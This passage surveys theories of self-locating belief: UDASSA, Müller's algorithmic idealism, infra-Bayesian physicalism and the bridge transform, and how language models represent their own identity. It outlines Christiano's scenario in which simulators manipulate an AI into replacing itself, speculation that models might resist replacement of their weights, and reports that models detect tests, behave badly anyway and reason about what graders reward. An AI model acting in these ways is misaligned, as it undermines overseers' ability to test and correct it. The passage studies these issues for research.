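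Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, adds that the weights depend on the choice of universal machine and that no machine seems uniquely suitable. Finney had worried that one machine might make heads more likely and another tails. Christiano admitted he had no idea how to choose, but hoped for a good argument. Dai also worried that an AI with this prior would "be forever stuck with the idea" that uncomputable phenomena can't exist, whatever evidence it saw.

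Dai also pointed out that UDASSA gives no distribution over future experiences. Suppose someone copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow. Should you expect to end up as the original with probability 1/2, because the first copying gave you two possible futures, or 1/3, because there will be three people? UDASSA assigns weights to the three later observer-moments but has no rule for which of them continues your present one. A strict defender can reply that there is no fact about which one will be you, and that you should base decisions on the observer-moments' weights without linking the moments to each other. This is consistent, but a person about to be copied still has no answer to what she should expect.

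### Algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller treats that question as fundamental in *Algorithmic idealism* (2025). He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him on a computer. The patient asks whether he will really wake up in the simulation. His doctor replies that there is a person now and there will be a simulation later, and that there is nothing else to know. Müller thinks the patient's question should have an answer, and that the answer shouldn't depend on where the patient is in a world.

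Müller's first postulate is that an agent's *self state*, an abstract pattern, contains everything about the agent at a given moment. The second is that the self state determines how likely each possible next state is, and that these likelihoods are the ones a universal method of induction would assign.

Müller's simplest version, the *bit model*, comes from an earlier paper, *Law without law* (2017). A self state is a finite string of bits, and each step adds a 0 or a 1 with the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. In the example with three programs, an agent in state 0101 would move to 01010 with probability 9/11 and to 01011 with probability 2/11. Solomonoff treats these probabilities as forecasts about a world that produces the bits, whereas Müller treats them as the law that produces the bits, with no underlying world.

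He therefore has to explain why we seem to live in a world. Suppose μ is a computable process and K(μ) is the length of its shortest program. Müller proved that, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the agent's probabilities converge to those of μ. For example, the agent's experience has at least a 1/1,024 chance of settling into the pattern of a particular process whose shortest program is ten bits long. The agent can then predict its experience as if it lived in the world that the program computes. The guaranteed probability is higher for simpler worlds, which fits the fact that our physical laws seem simple.

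We need a similar explanation for other people. If I see a friend in my apparent world, the physics of that world gives probabilities for what his brain will do next, and his self state gives probabilities for what he will experience next. Müller shows that, in the bit model, the two sets of probabilities converge as the friend's state gains more data, provided that the world is computable. The friend and I then share a world for practical purposes.

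However, events in a simulated or physical world can differ from what an observer is likely to see next. Müller imagines a simulated being called Charlie, whose memories all point to a simple, orderly world. Someone alters the simulation to put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house, and the figure on the screen looks astonished. But Charlie's self state before the intervention contained no sign of a rabbit, so her most likely next experience is of an ordinary day. Müller calls the astonished figure a *probabilistic changeling*. It may be conscious and remember being Charlie, but it is a very unlikely continuation of her.

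### Duplicates and Boltzmann brains

Suppose someone makes 100 duplicates of me, and 99 of them will wake up in blue rooms and one in a red room. If the locators are equally long, UDASSA gives the 99 observer-moments in blue rooms 99% of the weight, but it doesn't determine which observer-moment I will experience. According to Müller, I am the pattern that all the duplicates share rather than any one of them. What I should expect to see depends on which experience is the simpler continuation of my present state, not on how many duplicates wake up in each colour of room.

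Müller defines the bit model's predictions as those that hold for every choice of universal machine. This avoids picking one arbitrarily, but the theory can then fail to make a definite prediction. If neither colour continues a pattern in my state, one machine may assign a higher probability to blue and another to red. So the person who is copied today and whose copy is copied tomorrow may still not get a definite probability from the theory.

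| | UDASSA | Algorithmic idealism |
|---|---|---|
| What has a probability | the present observer-moment | the next self state |
| "Which copy am I?" | depends on the weights of the locators | has no answer, because the agent is not one of the copies |
| More duplicates | can add weight | make no difference |
| Boltzmann brains | have little weight, because they are hard to locate | don't affect what the agent should expect |

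Müller argues that it is a mistake to ask whether I am a Boltzmann brain. An ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain may both represent my present state, but they are about to change in very different ways. My state is full of memories of a regular world, and induction extends those regularities, so I should expect another ordinary moment on Earth. The Boltzmann brain that sees its surroundings dissolve is a changeling. UDASSA could, in principle, favour a Boltzmann brain with an unusually short locator, but Müller's answer does not depend on locators.

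*Realism about the external world* (2026) questions what the "you" in Müller's postulates refers to. If selves exist in addition to the states and move between them, it is unclear whether anybody is in the states they don't move to, such as the changeling's. The paper calls this option untenable. If selves are only patterns among the states, the view is much like the philosopher Derek Parfit's "bundle theory". But then it is harder to say what makes one possible next state my future rather than somebody else's, which is the question Müller's theory was supposed to answer.

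The theory's distinctive predictions would also be hard to test. Müller designed the theory to agree with ordinary physics in the long run wherever ordinary physics applies. Where the two differ, only the agent can find out what happens, since a simulated patient, for example, will report having woken up whether or not the original patient did.

Müller regards the bit model as preliminary. Each step only adds a bit, so every state records all earlier ones and the agent can never forget anything. He is working on a version that allows forgetting. Applying the theory to a physical brain or computer also requires a rule for encoding that system as bits, much as Cai needed a rule for turning tiles into colours. Müller's convergence result covers any computable encoding that only adds bits, but it applies in the long run, and two encodings of the same brain can give different probabilities for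 the next moment.

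## Beliefs about which computations the physical world runs

UDASSA needs a program to locate an observer in a physical world, and Müller's theory needs a rule for encoding a brain as bits. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a belief space intended to require neither. Its outcomes specify the state of the physical world, what each program outputs, and which of those outputs affect the physical world. An agent locates itself by checking whether the world runs the agent's program.

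### What a Cartesian agent gets wrong

A Cartesian agent such as AIXI needs hypotheses that predict its observations, so it can't use the laws of physics as a hypothesis without a bridge rule that translates physical states into observations. Kosoy told Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that the laws may be simple and elegant, but the rule that turns quantum fields into camera pixels is "something monstrous". A prior that favours short programs therefore penalises the correct theory because its bridge rule is complex.

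Kosoy and Appel argue that a bridge rule of a given length can hurt an agent that has to act far more than it hurts a predictor. A 1,000-bit bridge rule adds at most 1,000 bits to the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor. But a 20-digit password takes only about 66 bits to write down, and an agent that has to guess it may need 10²⁰ attempts.

Bridge rules also distort what the agent finds plausible. Suppose someone is about to throw a towel over the agent's camera. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, after which a constant of nature changes. "Every pixel is black" is simple to describe in terms of the agent's inputs, so this hypothesis might be only 20 bits longer than ordinary physics. It would then keep about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, no matter how long the agent watched with the camera uncovered. The same hypothesis is very complicated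 to state in physical terms, because the law would have to pick out one camera from all the matter in the universe.

A Cartesian agent such as AIXI also can't favour a hypothesis for explaining why the agent exists, because its hypotheses begin with its first input and the whole set-up assumes its existence. People, by contrast, favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains how we got here.

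Kosoy's last complaint, about safety, comes from an argument by Paul Christiano. Suppose a universe with simple laws contains intelligent beings who want to influence ours, and who work out that somebody here will build a powerful AI. They simulate what that AI would see and write the results somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of a row of electrons. The AI can then explain its inputs by our universe with a long bridge rule for its camera, or by the simulators' universe with a short bridge rule for the electrons. If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter overall, the AI gives it 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the first.

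The simulators can then choose what the AI predicts. They copy our world faithfully until an important moment, then make it look as if something terrible will happen unless the AI replaces itself with a program they designed. The prediction is false in our world, but the AI can't find this out before it acts, and if it complies, it may never find out, because it doesn't see what would have happened otherwise.

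The argument requires the simulators to predict which AI is worth simulating, and their universe must remain simpler even after one adds the information needed to pick out that AI's inputs. Kosoy thinks this addition may be small. In the ordinary explanation, it is arbitrary that the agent is this AI rather than a clump of dust, whereas simulators would have a reason to single out a powerful AI. She concedes that the scenario sounds absurd, but finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

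### Sets of distributions

The "infra-Bayesian" part of the proposal replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary uncertainty, which an agent can average over, from *Knightian uncertainty*, where the agent has no grounds for choosing the weights. An infra-Bayesian agent represents Knightian uncertainty by keeping several distributions without ranking them by likelihood, and it judges each act by its worst expected result over the set.

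Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1, and getting wet means a loss of 4. Going without the umbrella has a worst expected loss of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which is more than 1, so an agent that minimizes its worst expected loss takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who settled on 0.2 would expect to lose 0.8 without the umbrella and would leave it at home. The agent's set of probabilities has to be *convex*, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members.

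Using sets of distributions as hypotheses helps when no single distribution the agent considers is correct. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent receives a bit every day. The bits on even days follow a learnable pattern, but the agent has no idea what determines the bits on odd days. A Bayesian might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If a third of them are 1s, none of its hypotheses is right, and it can fail to learn even the pattern on the even days. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the even bits and allow every distribution for the odd ones. The set then only has to contain the true distribution, which is easier than having that exact distribution as a hypothesis. The drawback is that the agent becomes cautious. If its set allows every probability of rain, it will carry the umbrella every day.

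### What programs output and what the world depends on

Kosoy and Appel build their outcomes from two lists. The first, Γ, contains every way of assigning outputs to programs. If there are two programs, P and Q, and each outputs 0 or 1, then Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11, with P's output written first. Only one assignment is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which. (Γ gives an output even to programs that never finish. This does no harm, because no evidence could ever contradict it.)

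The second list, Φ, contains the possible physical states, each a complete history of the universe. Φ can differ between hypotheses, so one can describe atoms and another quantum fields. A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ, such as the belief that a certain screen shows whatever P outputs.

The *bridge transform* turns this belief about pairs (γ, φ) into a belief about triples (γ, α, φ), where α is the set of assignments that the physical state leaves open. If all the assignments in α give a program the same output, the world runs that program. If they give different outputs, nothing physical depends on the output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. A world that leaves the answer open can't contain anyone who has worked it out, a calculator that has displayed it, or 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

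In the interview with Filan, Kosoy explained the idea counterfactually, saying that the world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different.

The formal definition uses *contributions*, which are like probability distributions except that the weights can add up to less than 1. Whenever Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one. A contribution ω over triples belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if it passes two tests:

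1. ω(γ, α, φ) = 0 whenever γ is not in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution ω_s belongs to Θ, where

ω_s(γ′, φ) = Σ ω(γ, α, φ), summed over all γ and α such that s(γ) = γ′ and γ′ is in α.

The first test requires that the physical state not rule out the correct assignment. The second changes the programs' outputs according to s, discards any weight where the new assignment is not in α, and checks that the result is still compatible with Θ. If the physical state leaves an output open, changing that output shouldn't produce anything that the agent's hypothesis excludes.

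### Two programs and a screen

Suppose the world consists of a screen that shows P's output and doesn't depend on Q. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about what the programs output, so Θ contains every contribution in which the screen matches P. If the screen shows 0, the candidates for α include the following.

| α | Passes the tests? | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {00, 01} | yes | runs | doesn't run |
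| {00} | yes | runs | runs |
| {00, 10} | no | doesn't run | runs |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | no | doesn't run | doesn't run |

The third row fails because s can change 00 to 10. The new assignment is in α, so the weight stays, and the result is a world where P outputs 1 and the screen shows 0, which Θ excludes. The fourth row fails for the same reason. P therefore runs in every case the transform allows, while Q may or may not run.

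Now suppose the screen shows 1 if the outputs of P and Q match and 0 if they differ. When it shows 1, α can be {00, 11}. The world then runs neither P nor Q individually, but it determines that their outputs are equal. A list of the programs that run could not express this, so α has to be a set of assignments.

Whether P runs can also be a matter of probability. A faulty screen that shows P's output 90% of the time and the opposite digit 10% of the time behaves like one that shows the output with probability 0.8 and a random digit otherwise. The distributions for the two possible outputs overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is the highest probability the transform allows for P not running.

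The definition may not be final. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the transform to a physical theory, says that using every function s is concise but not fully principled. A function can scramble whole assignments regardless of which program produced which output.

### Why a single distribution isn't enough

The transform requires Knightian uncertainty about what the programs output. If an agent is certain that P outputs 0, Θ excludes every case in which P outputs 1. α then can't contain such a case, so P counts as running even in a world that consists of a blank wall.

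A single distribution that leaves the output uncertain has nearly the same effect. Suppose it gives each of P's two outputs probability 1/2, again with only a blank wall. Take a contribution with total weight 1 that leaves P's output open with weight 0.2. One of the outputs, say 0, gets at least half of the remaining 0.8. If s changes every open case to 0, then 0 gets at least 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is more than the 1/2 that the agent's belief allows. Any open weight above zero would also push one output above 1/2, so in every contribution with total weight 1, the blank wall runs P. An agent whose set includes every probability for P's output avoids this, because 0.6 is then permitted.

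Having a single distribution also distorts the agent's choices. To evaluate an act, the agent keeps only the contributions that give its other acts no weight. If its distribution gives a 10% chance that it will raise its right hand, the contributions it keeps for that act have a total weight of at most 0.1. The expected loss from raising that hand then looks small only because the agent didn't expect to raise it. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about its own act, each option can keep its full weight.

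### Finding oneself by source code

An agent's program takes a history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action, so the program with a fixed input can be one of the programs in Γ. Let P be the agent's program after seeing a red room, let Q be the same program after seeing a green room, and let the outputs 0 and 1 stand for raising the left or right hand. If the physical world depends on P's output, it runs the agent with a red room as input. The hypothesis then predicts that the agent sees a red room, without needing an added rule about eyes or cameras.

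The agent has to know its own source code. Programmers can arrange this with *quining*, a standard technique that gives a program access to its own text. A hypothesis can also imply that the world never runs the agent, so the agent no longer assumes that it exists. Hypotheses that predict the agent's existence affect its choices more, because its choices make no difference in worlds that don't contain it.

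Physical copies don't count separately. In the example of one server or three, every copy receives the same input, so the world runs the same program with the same input whether the coin lands heads or tails. There are no positions T1, T2 and T3 to divide probability among, so the extra copies give no reason to move the probability of heads away from 1/2. If the operators gave each copy its server number, the copies would have different inputs and so would count as different programs. Like Christiano, Kosoy doubts that identical copies can be counted, since it is unclear whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors runs one copy or two.

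For each policy, the agent considers the triples in which its program follows that policy and finds the worst expected loss over the corresponding contributions. It then picks the policy for which this loss is lowest. Like Dai's agent, it chooses a policy in advance instead of conditioning on what it sees. But Kosoy and Appel add an exception for false memories. If somebody runs the program on a history the agent never experienced, the agent treats the output as outside its control. Otherwise it could never trust its memory enough to learn from it.

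The loss depends only on γ and α, so an agent's goals concern which programs run and what they output. This avoids ontological crises, because the goals aren't defined in terms of atoms or fields and can stay the same when a new hypothesis changes the list of physical states. It also commits the agent to the controversial view that a simulation of something is as good as the real thing. An agent that wants paperclips has to want the world to run a computation that contains paperclips, whether they are real or simulated. It can't share a person's preference for a real forest over a perfect simulation of one.

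### More programs can never be worse

In the table for the screen, α could be {00, 01} or the smaller set {00}. In general, if the transform allows some set α, it also allows any smaller set that still contains the correct assignment. The transform can therefore establish that a program runs, but it can never rule out that a program runs. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* likewise states that the highest probability that the agent makes a given observation is always 1.

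Kosoy's reason is that any description of the world might be a coarse version of a finer one. A world described in terms of quantum fields might have smaller parts, and those parts might run programs that don't appear in that description.

Combined with worst-case choice, this leads to the *monotonicity principle* that running more programs can never increase the agent's loss. Suppose Q simulates a person in pain, and the agent's loss is 1 if Q runs and 0 if it doesn't. The worst case is always that Q runs, so the expected loss is 1 whatever the agent does, and the agent has no reason to switch off a computer that is running Q. If Q instead simulates a pleasant life and the losses are reversed, the worst case is that Q doesn't run, so the agent has a reason to build a computer to make sure Q runs.

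Kosoy called this the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. A selfish agent has to regard its own death as the worst outcome, and a less selfish one the destruction of everything it cares about. Under the framework, adding another world can't make things worse, even if everyone in it is miserable, yet most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

Kosoy and Appel considered several replies. Perhaps humans aren't physicalist agents, since evolution had no need to make us think of ourselves as ordinary parts of the universe. Perhaps people who seem to prefer death to suffering give some probability to an afterlife, which would make death look better than the worst possible outcome. Or perhaps one should accept the principle despite its oddness. They also suggested that an AI with such goals would rarely do much harm, since it would go wrong mainly when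 choosing between total destruction and something worse. But a mistake would matter most in that choice, and they acknowledged that they might have overlooked other failures.

### The conservative bridge transform

Ogren removed the principle with a modified transform, the *conservative bridge transform*, and credits the mathematics to Kosoy. It starts from the contributions in Br(Θ) and keeps only the maximal ones, those whose weight can't move to larger sets α. It then adds the results of applying the functions s to these, fills in the averages, and includes all smaller contributions.

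In the screen example, only {00, 01} remains when the screen shows 0, so the new transform yields the belief that the world runs P and doesn't run Q. An agent that dislikes Q now has a reason to switch it off, because doing so lowers the agent's worst expected loss. Ogren also proved that the conservative transform can produce every belief about running programs that meets two basic conditions. The correct assignment must always be in α, and if the physical state doesn't rule out an output, the belief must allow for that output being correct.

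The second condition implies that nobody can be certain of a program's exact output unless the world runs that program somewhere. An agent that wants to avoid simulating a person in pain can therefore use rough reasoning to conclude that an experience would be unpleasant, but it should avoid computing every detail, because that would amount to running the simulation. Ogren warns that such scruples could interfere with learning, and suggests that an agent might have to ignore them for computations on one trusted machine.

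Under the conservative transform, learning more can add possibilities to the result, which never happens under the original. Ogren's counterexample has one program, with possible outputs 1 and 2, and one physical state.

| What the agent believes | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the output | the program may or may not run | the program doesn't run |
| The output is 1 | the program runs | the program runs |

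In the conservative column, the agent is certain that the program doesn't run until it learns the output, and then becomes certain that it does. But a completely ignorant agent shouldn't be certain that physics and computation are unconnected. The original transform avoids that mistake but makes a different one, because it can't rule out that a given program is running.

### A test on quantum mechanics, and what is unproved

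Quantum theory gives probabilities for the result of any one measurement, but it doesn't give a joint distribution for the results of all possible measurements. Infra-Bayesian physicalism can represent this directly with a hypothesis that fixes the usual probabilities for each measurement and leaves the correlations between incompatible measurements to Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she expected this approach to reproduce the normal predictions with a single universe and, except in strange experiments on oneself, a single copy of each observer.

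*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* worked this out for a simple agent with a memory tape and found only approximate agreement with textbook quantum theory. If quantum theory makes an event very unlikely, the transform gives a probability close to 1 to the possibility that no copy of the agent observes it. However, the probabilities of particular histories don't always match the textbook ones. The world can also run the agent on two incompatible histories at once, which makes the result a form of the many-worlds interpretation.

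The basic theory covers only finitely many programs and physical states. Ogren expects the extension to infinite sets to go smoothly, though Kosoy has found that an infinite set of programs needs additional mathematical structure. The theory also requires an agent to have source code, which excludes some agents. AIXI isn't computable, so it has no finite program to look for in the world and no straightforward physicalist version.

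A designer still has to choose a prior over hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel wanted one that favours simple hypotheses but did not define it. With such a prior, simulators could still try to mislead a physicalist agent, because their universe might have simpler laws than ours. They would no longer gain from offering a simpler bridge rule. Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree about whether they were in a simulation.

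The 2021 work proved no limit on an agent's losses, although Kosoy expected a simple result to hold: if an agent can find out by experiment which universe it is in, without adding to its losses, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. In 2025 Ogren still listed the lack of a learning theory as the framework's biggest gap.

In 2026, Aryal and colleagues studied set-valued beliefs by themselves and built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles one-step decisions with finitely many outcomes. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case results were better than those of standard learning agents. It also took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

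*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) is about a learner that repeatedly picks from a range of options. The true hypothesis gives each option a set of distributions, and an adversary chooses from that set every round. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient method whose total shortfall from the best result that the true hypothesis guarantees grows roughly as √T over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The method requires the sets to satisfy certain linear equations. They also proved that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient method for those versions is unlikely to exist. Neither paper uses the bridge transform, so there is still no such guarantee for an agent that has to find its own program in the world.

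## What present AI systems take themselves to be

The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent has to write down a list of programs and physical states. Nobody writes such a list for the language models behind present chatbots and software agents. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, describes these models as statistical models of the distribution of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole string:

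P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

A language model's probabilities over strings of tokens form a belief space in Kolmogorov's sense, with the strings as its outcomes. No string is a possible world or marks a position in one. If the model also has beliefs about coins, servers or itself, researchers have to infer them from its behavior or internal states.

### Why a token's probability isn't a belief

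Suppose a model reads "The coin landed" and gives the next word probability 0.5 of being "heads", 0.3 of being "tails" and 0.2 of being "on". We can't conclude that the model is 50% confident the coin landed heads, because "on" might continue as "on heads", "on its edge" or "on the carpet". We would have to add up the probabilities of all the continuations that mean the coin landed heads, and many continuations never mention the result.

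Even then, the total would only be a forecast about text. A good model gives "luck" a probability near 1 after "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad" because that is what people write, whether or not the model believes that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

A chatbot's replies consist of tokens too, so the probability of "yes" is also the chance that the chatbot will say yes. Operators can change that chance with a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of token is. If "heads" has probability 0.6 and "tails" 0.4, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both numbers and rescales them to about 0.69 and 0.31, even though the model has received no new information about the coin.

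Token probabilities carry some information about what a model knows. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* cites earlier research in which the probability of a token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, correlates with the answer being correct. Each multiple-choice answer has only one letter, so its probability isn't split among different wordings. Asking the model to state its confidence is less reliable. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* points out that the number may only be a prediction of what people tend to write in that context.

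In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for a model's beliefs in its internal representations and its dispositions to act. That seems the right place to look, but what we find there depends on what we count as a belief. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the dispute over whether these models have human-like cognition to deep disagreements about language and cognition themselves.

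### What "I" could refer to

When a chatbot writes "I", the word could refer to the trained parameters (the *weights*), to one running instance of them, to one conversation, or to a persona the model adopts. The number of positions the system could occupy depends on which of these "I" refers to.

Suppose a company tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs a model on one server, which handles four conversations, and the model plays a tutor in all of them. On tails, it runs the same model on three servers, which handle two conversations each, and the model plays a tutor in five of the six conversations and a sales agent in the other. The system knows this arrangement but not the result of the toss or its own position. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the probability of each outcome is proportional to the number of positions it contains.

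| What "I" refers to | Positions if heads | Positions if tails | Probability of heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A running instance | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| A conversation | 4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| A persona | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 in every row, but the rows differ once the system learns that it is a tutor. The probability of heads then rises to 2/3 if the system counts personas, but only to 6/11, or about 0.55, if it counts conversations. So anyone applying a rule for self-location to a language model first has to decide what the model is.

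The candidates also overlap. Zakharova quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that several data centres may process different steps of a single conversation. The answer to "Which server am I on?" may therefore change during a single reply.

### "The Artificial Self"

*The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that several of these boundaries are coherent and that none is obviously the correct one. It also lists three others: the model together with its tools and memory, the succession of related models, and all the instances running at once.

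What an AI system identifies with could affect its behaviour. A system that identifies with its weights might resist their replacement, while one that identifies with a persona might try to get its transcripts into the next model's training data. For a system that identifies with the whole model family, replacement by a newer model is more like growing older.

The paper also describes a real case of self-locating uncertainty. A user who gets a refusal can often roll the conversation back and try a different approach. The model reading the new request has no memory of the earlier attempts, so it can't tell whether this is the first or the tenth. The paper concludes that such a system should rely more on fixed policies than on case-by-case justification. Under the updateless theories, copies that can't tell themselves apart should do much the same.

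The paper adds that a language model predicts which agent is speaking, what world that agent is in, and what the agent will say. When newer assistants from other companies wrongly claimed to be ChatGPT, the claim was a reasonable guess given the text they were trained on. These predictions about agents and their worlds are the closest the paper comes to an implicit space of centred worlds, but nobody has listed the worlds in that space or their weights.

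### Which identities models prefer

*Models differ in identity propensities* reports experiments that accompany the paper. The first experiment used 15 models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave each model an identity in its *system prompt*, the operator's opening instructions. They then told the model that its identity might change, showed it seven identity descriptions under neutral labels, and asked it to rate switching to each one. They ran every combination of model and starting identity ten times. The averages below exclude each model's ratings of the identity it already had.

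| Identity on offer | Mean rating, from −2 to +2 |
|---|---|
| The weights | +0.59 |
| The weights, in different words | +0.58 |
| A character, meaning a stable pattern of dispositions | +0.58 |
| A professional role | −0.02 |
| Membership of a research programme | −0.81 |
| A set of rules to follow | −0.96 |
| The weights, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

The first two rows are nearly equal, which suggests that the models were responding to what the descriptions meant and not to their phrasing.

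In a second experiment, 13 of the models chose among six coherent identities and a bare one, "You are {name}, an AI assistant", with the model's name filled in. Models that started with one of the six chose to keep it in 75% to 96% of trials, depending on the identity. When they started with the bare prompt, models chose a different identity in 84% of trials, and 11 of the 13 preferred the character identity to all the others.

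The models differed greatly. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the model family 4.4 out of 5 as an identity and the weights only 2.6. GPT-5.2 never preferred to remain a collective of instances. The identity on offer explained 22% to 55% of the variation in a model's ratings, and the identity the model already had explained 15% to 55%. According to the post, training may account for some of the preferences, since several companies teach their models how to describe themselves.

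Coherence matters less once a model has an identity. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports 4,200 further trials on five models, using contradictory versions of all six identities. Each coherent identity got a higher average rating than its contradictory version. But models that started with a contradictory identity rated that identity highest on average in 36 of 48 set-ups. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 did so in every set-up. Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed the contradictions and explained them away.

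These experiments all measure how models describe themselves. A model can give "I am the weights" the highest rating without having any belief about which server it is running on. The descriptions are also easy to change. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that eight widely used models favoured their own names and companies, and that when researchers told them they were a different model, the preference followed the false identity. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) likewise treats a model's self-reports as evidence of how it behaves under a given prompt, which doesn't by itself show that it has a self-model.

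What a system takes itself to be could indirectly affect its beliefs about self-location. If a system reasoned by SIA and took its identity from its prompt, an operator could change its probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/4 by telling it that it was a running instance rather than the weights. These experiments didn't test whether any model reasons this way.

### Finding the figure one controls

A video game with several similar figures is a more direct test, because the player can see the whole screen and still not know which figure she controls.

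Suppose a player controls one of four figures, and the other three each move in one of four directions at random every turn. She starts with a probability of 1/4 that she is any given figure. She presses "right", and only A and B move right, which rules out C and D and leaves A and B at 1/2 each. She then presses "up", and only A moves up, so she is A. An observer without the controls could watch the same moves and learn nothing about which figure was hers.

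*Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) gave 124 people games in which they had to work out which of several candidates was them. The people performed close to optimally, while well-known algorithms that learn games by trial and error were far from optimal.

*Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* (ICML 2025) put language models in a similar grid world, where each had to reach a goal without knowing in advance which figure it controlled. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, was near-optimal. OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, lacked the ability, but o3, another reasoning model, had it. The paper connects o3's success with more advanced training, including *backtracking*, which means abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier step. Three models are too few to establish that cause, and all three are now old.

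In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer reasoning models a broader task, playing simple games that showed every object only as a colour. The models had to work out from play what each object was and how it behaved. In one game, DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned at length at the start of each attempt and whenever it met something new, and only briefly in between. The models solved between 11% and 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for people. These scores depend on working out the rules and planning ahead, so they don't measure self-orienting by itself.

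The grid-world results are relevant to self-locating belief because complete knowledge of the board isn't enough to tell which figure the model controls. They don't show that a model assigns probabilities to the candidates, since it could succeed just by pressing a key and following whatever moves. The test also can't show how a model would divide its probability among positions that no key press could tell apart, such as the copies on three servers.

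### Whose message is this, and is it a test?

In a conversation, a model has to keep track of which speaker it is. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of 25 models with downloadable weights when the same text was placed in a message from the assistant, the user or the system. In 13 models, these states distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify the message as their own, while none of the other 12 models could. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for others.

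Li and colleagues then edited the mark. Removing it made the models stop claiming their own messages, and adding it to a user's message made them more likely to claim that message as theirs. In several models, the same edits changed which part the model played in a number-guessing game that never asked who had written what. The models' accuracy on arithmetic and on questions about the text stayed at 93% or higher, whatever the message's role. These results are evidence of a working representation of "my role in this conversation", which is a centred fact. But that representation concerns only the speakers in one conversation, and can't help a model tell two identical conversations apart.

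Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether 28 models could recognise their own ignorance. In a text game, people move objects between containers while others are out of the room. A player who may have missed a change should give up half a point to ask a teammate. When the models had to act without writing out any reasoning, none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance, although the newest matched people at tracking what a teammate knew. With written reasoning, several recent models also reached human level at recognising their own ignorance. The player is called "You" in the game, so the test measures whether a model can reason from a given position, not whether it can find its position.

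Models also make guesses about their situation. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* notes that models from different companies can often tell when someone is testing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identifies a set-up as artificial and behaves badly anyway. OpenAI reports that several leading models have, without special prompting, reasoned during training about what their grader would reward.

A model's uncertainty about whether it is being tested is self-locating in some cases but not others. If developers send a message 900 times in tests and real users send the same message 100 times, a model could know all these facts and still not know whether the message it is reading came from a developer or a user. If it gives each of the 1,000 instances equal weight, its probability of being in a test is 0.9. But if a message contains an invented company or an implausible email, a model can infer from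 these ordinary clues that it is in a test. Reports that models notice tests don't show which kind of reasoning the models used.

### The missing subject

Zakharova doubts that there is anyone for a language model's "I" to refer to. Her argument is about introspection, which she thinks requires a subject that lasts while it examines its own states. A chatbot's steps are separate processing events, connected mainly by a written record that the system rereads each time. Following Birch, she denies that such a record amounts to the psychological continuity that makes someone the same person over time. If first-person belief also needs a lasting subject, then a chatbot's statement "I am on server 2" doesn't express anyone's belief about their own location.

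Her second argument would apply even to a short-lived subject. Someone who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether she or somebody else is the hungry one. But a model that estimates its own temperature setting by rereading its reply is using public evidence, and could judge another system's reply the same way. The findings of Li and colleagues don't remove this worry. The models that recognise their own messages rely on an internal mark, but the mark follows the label on the message, so a model can recognise text it never wrote as its own.

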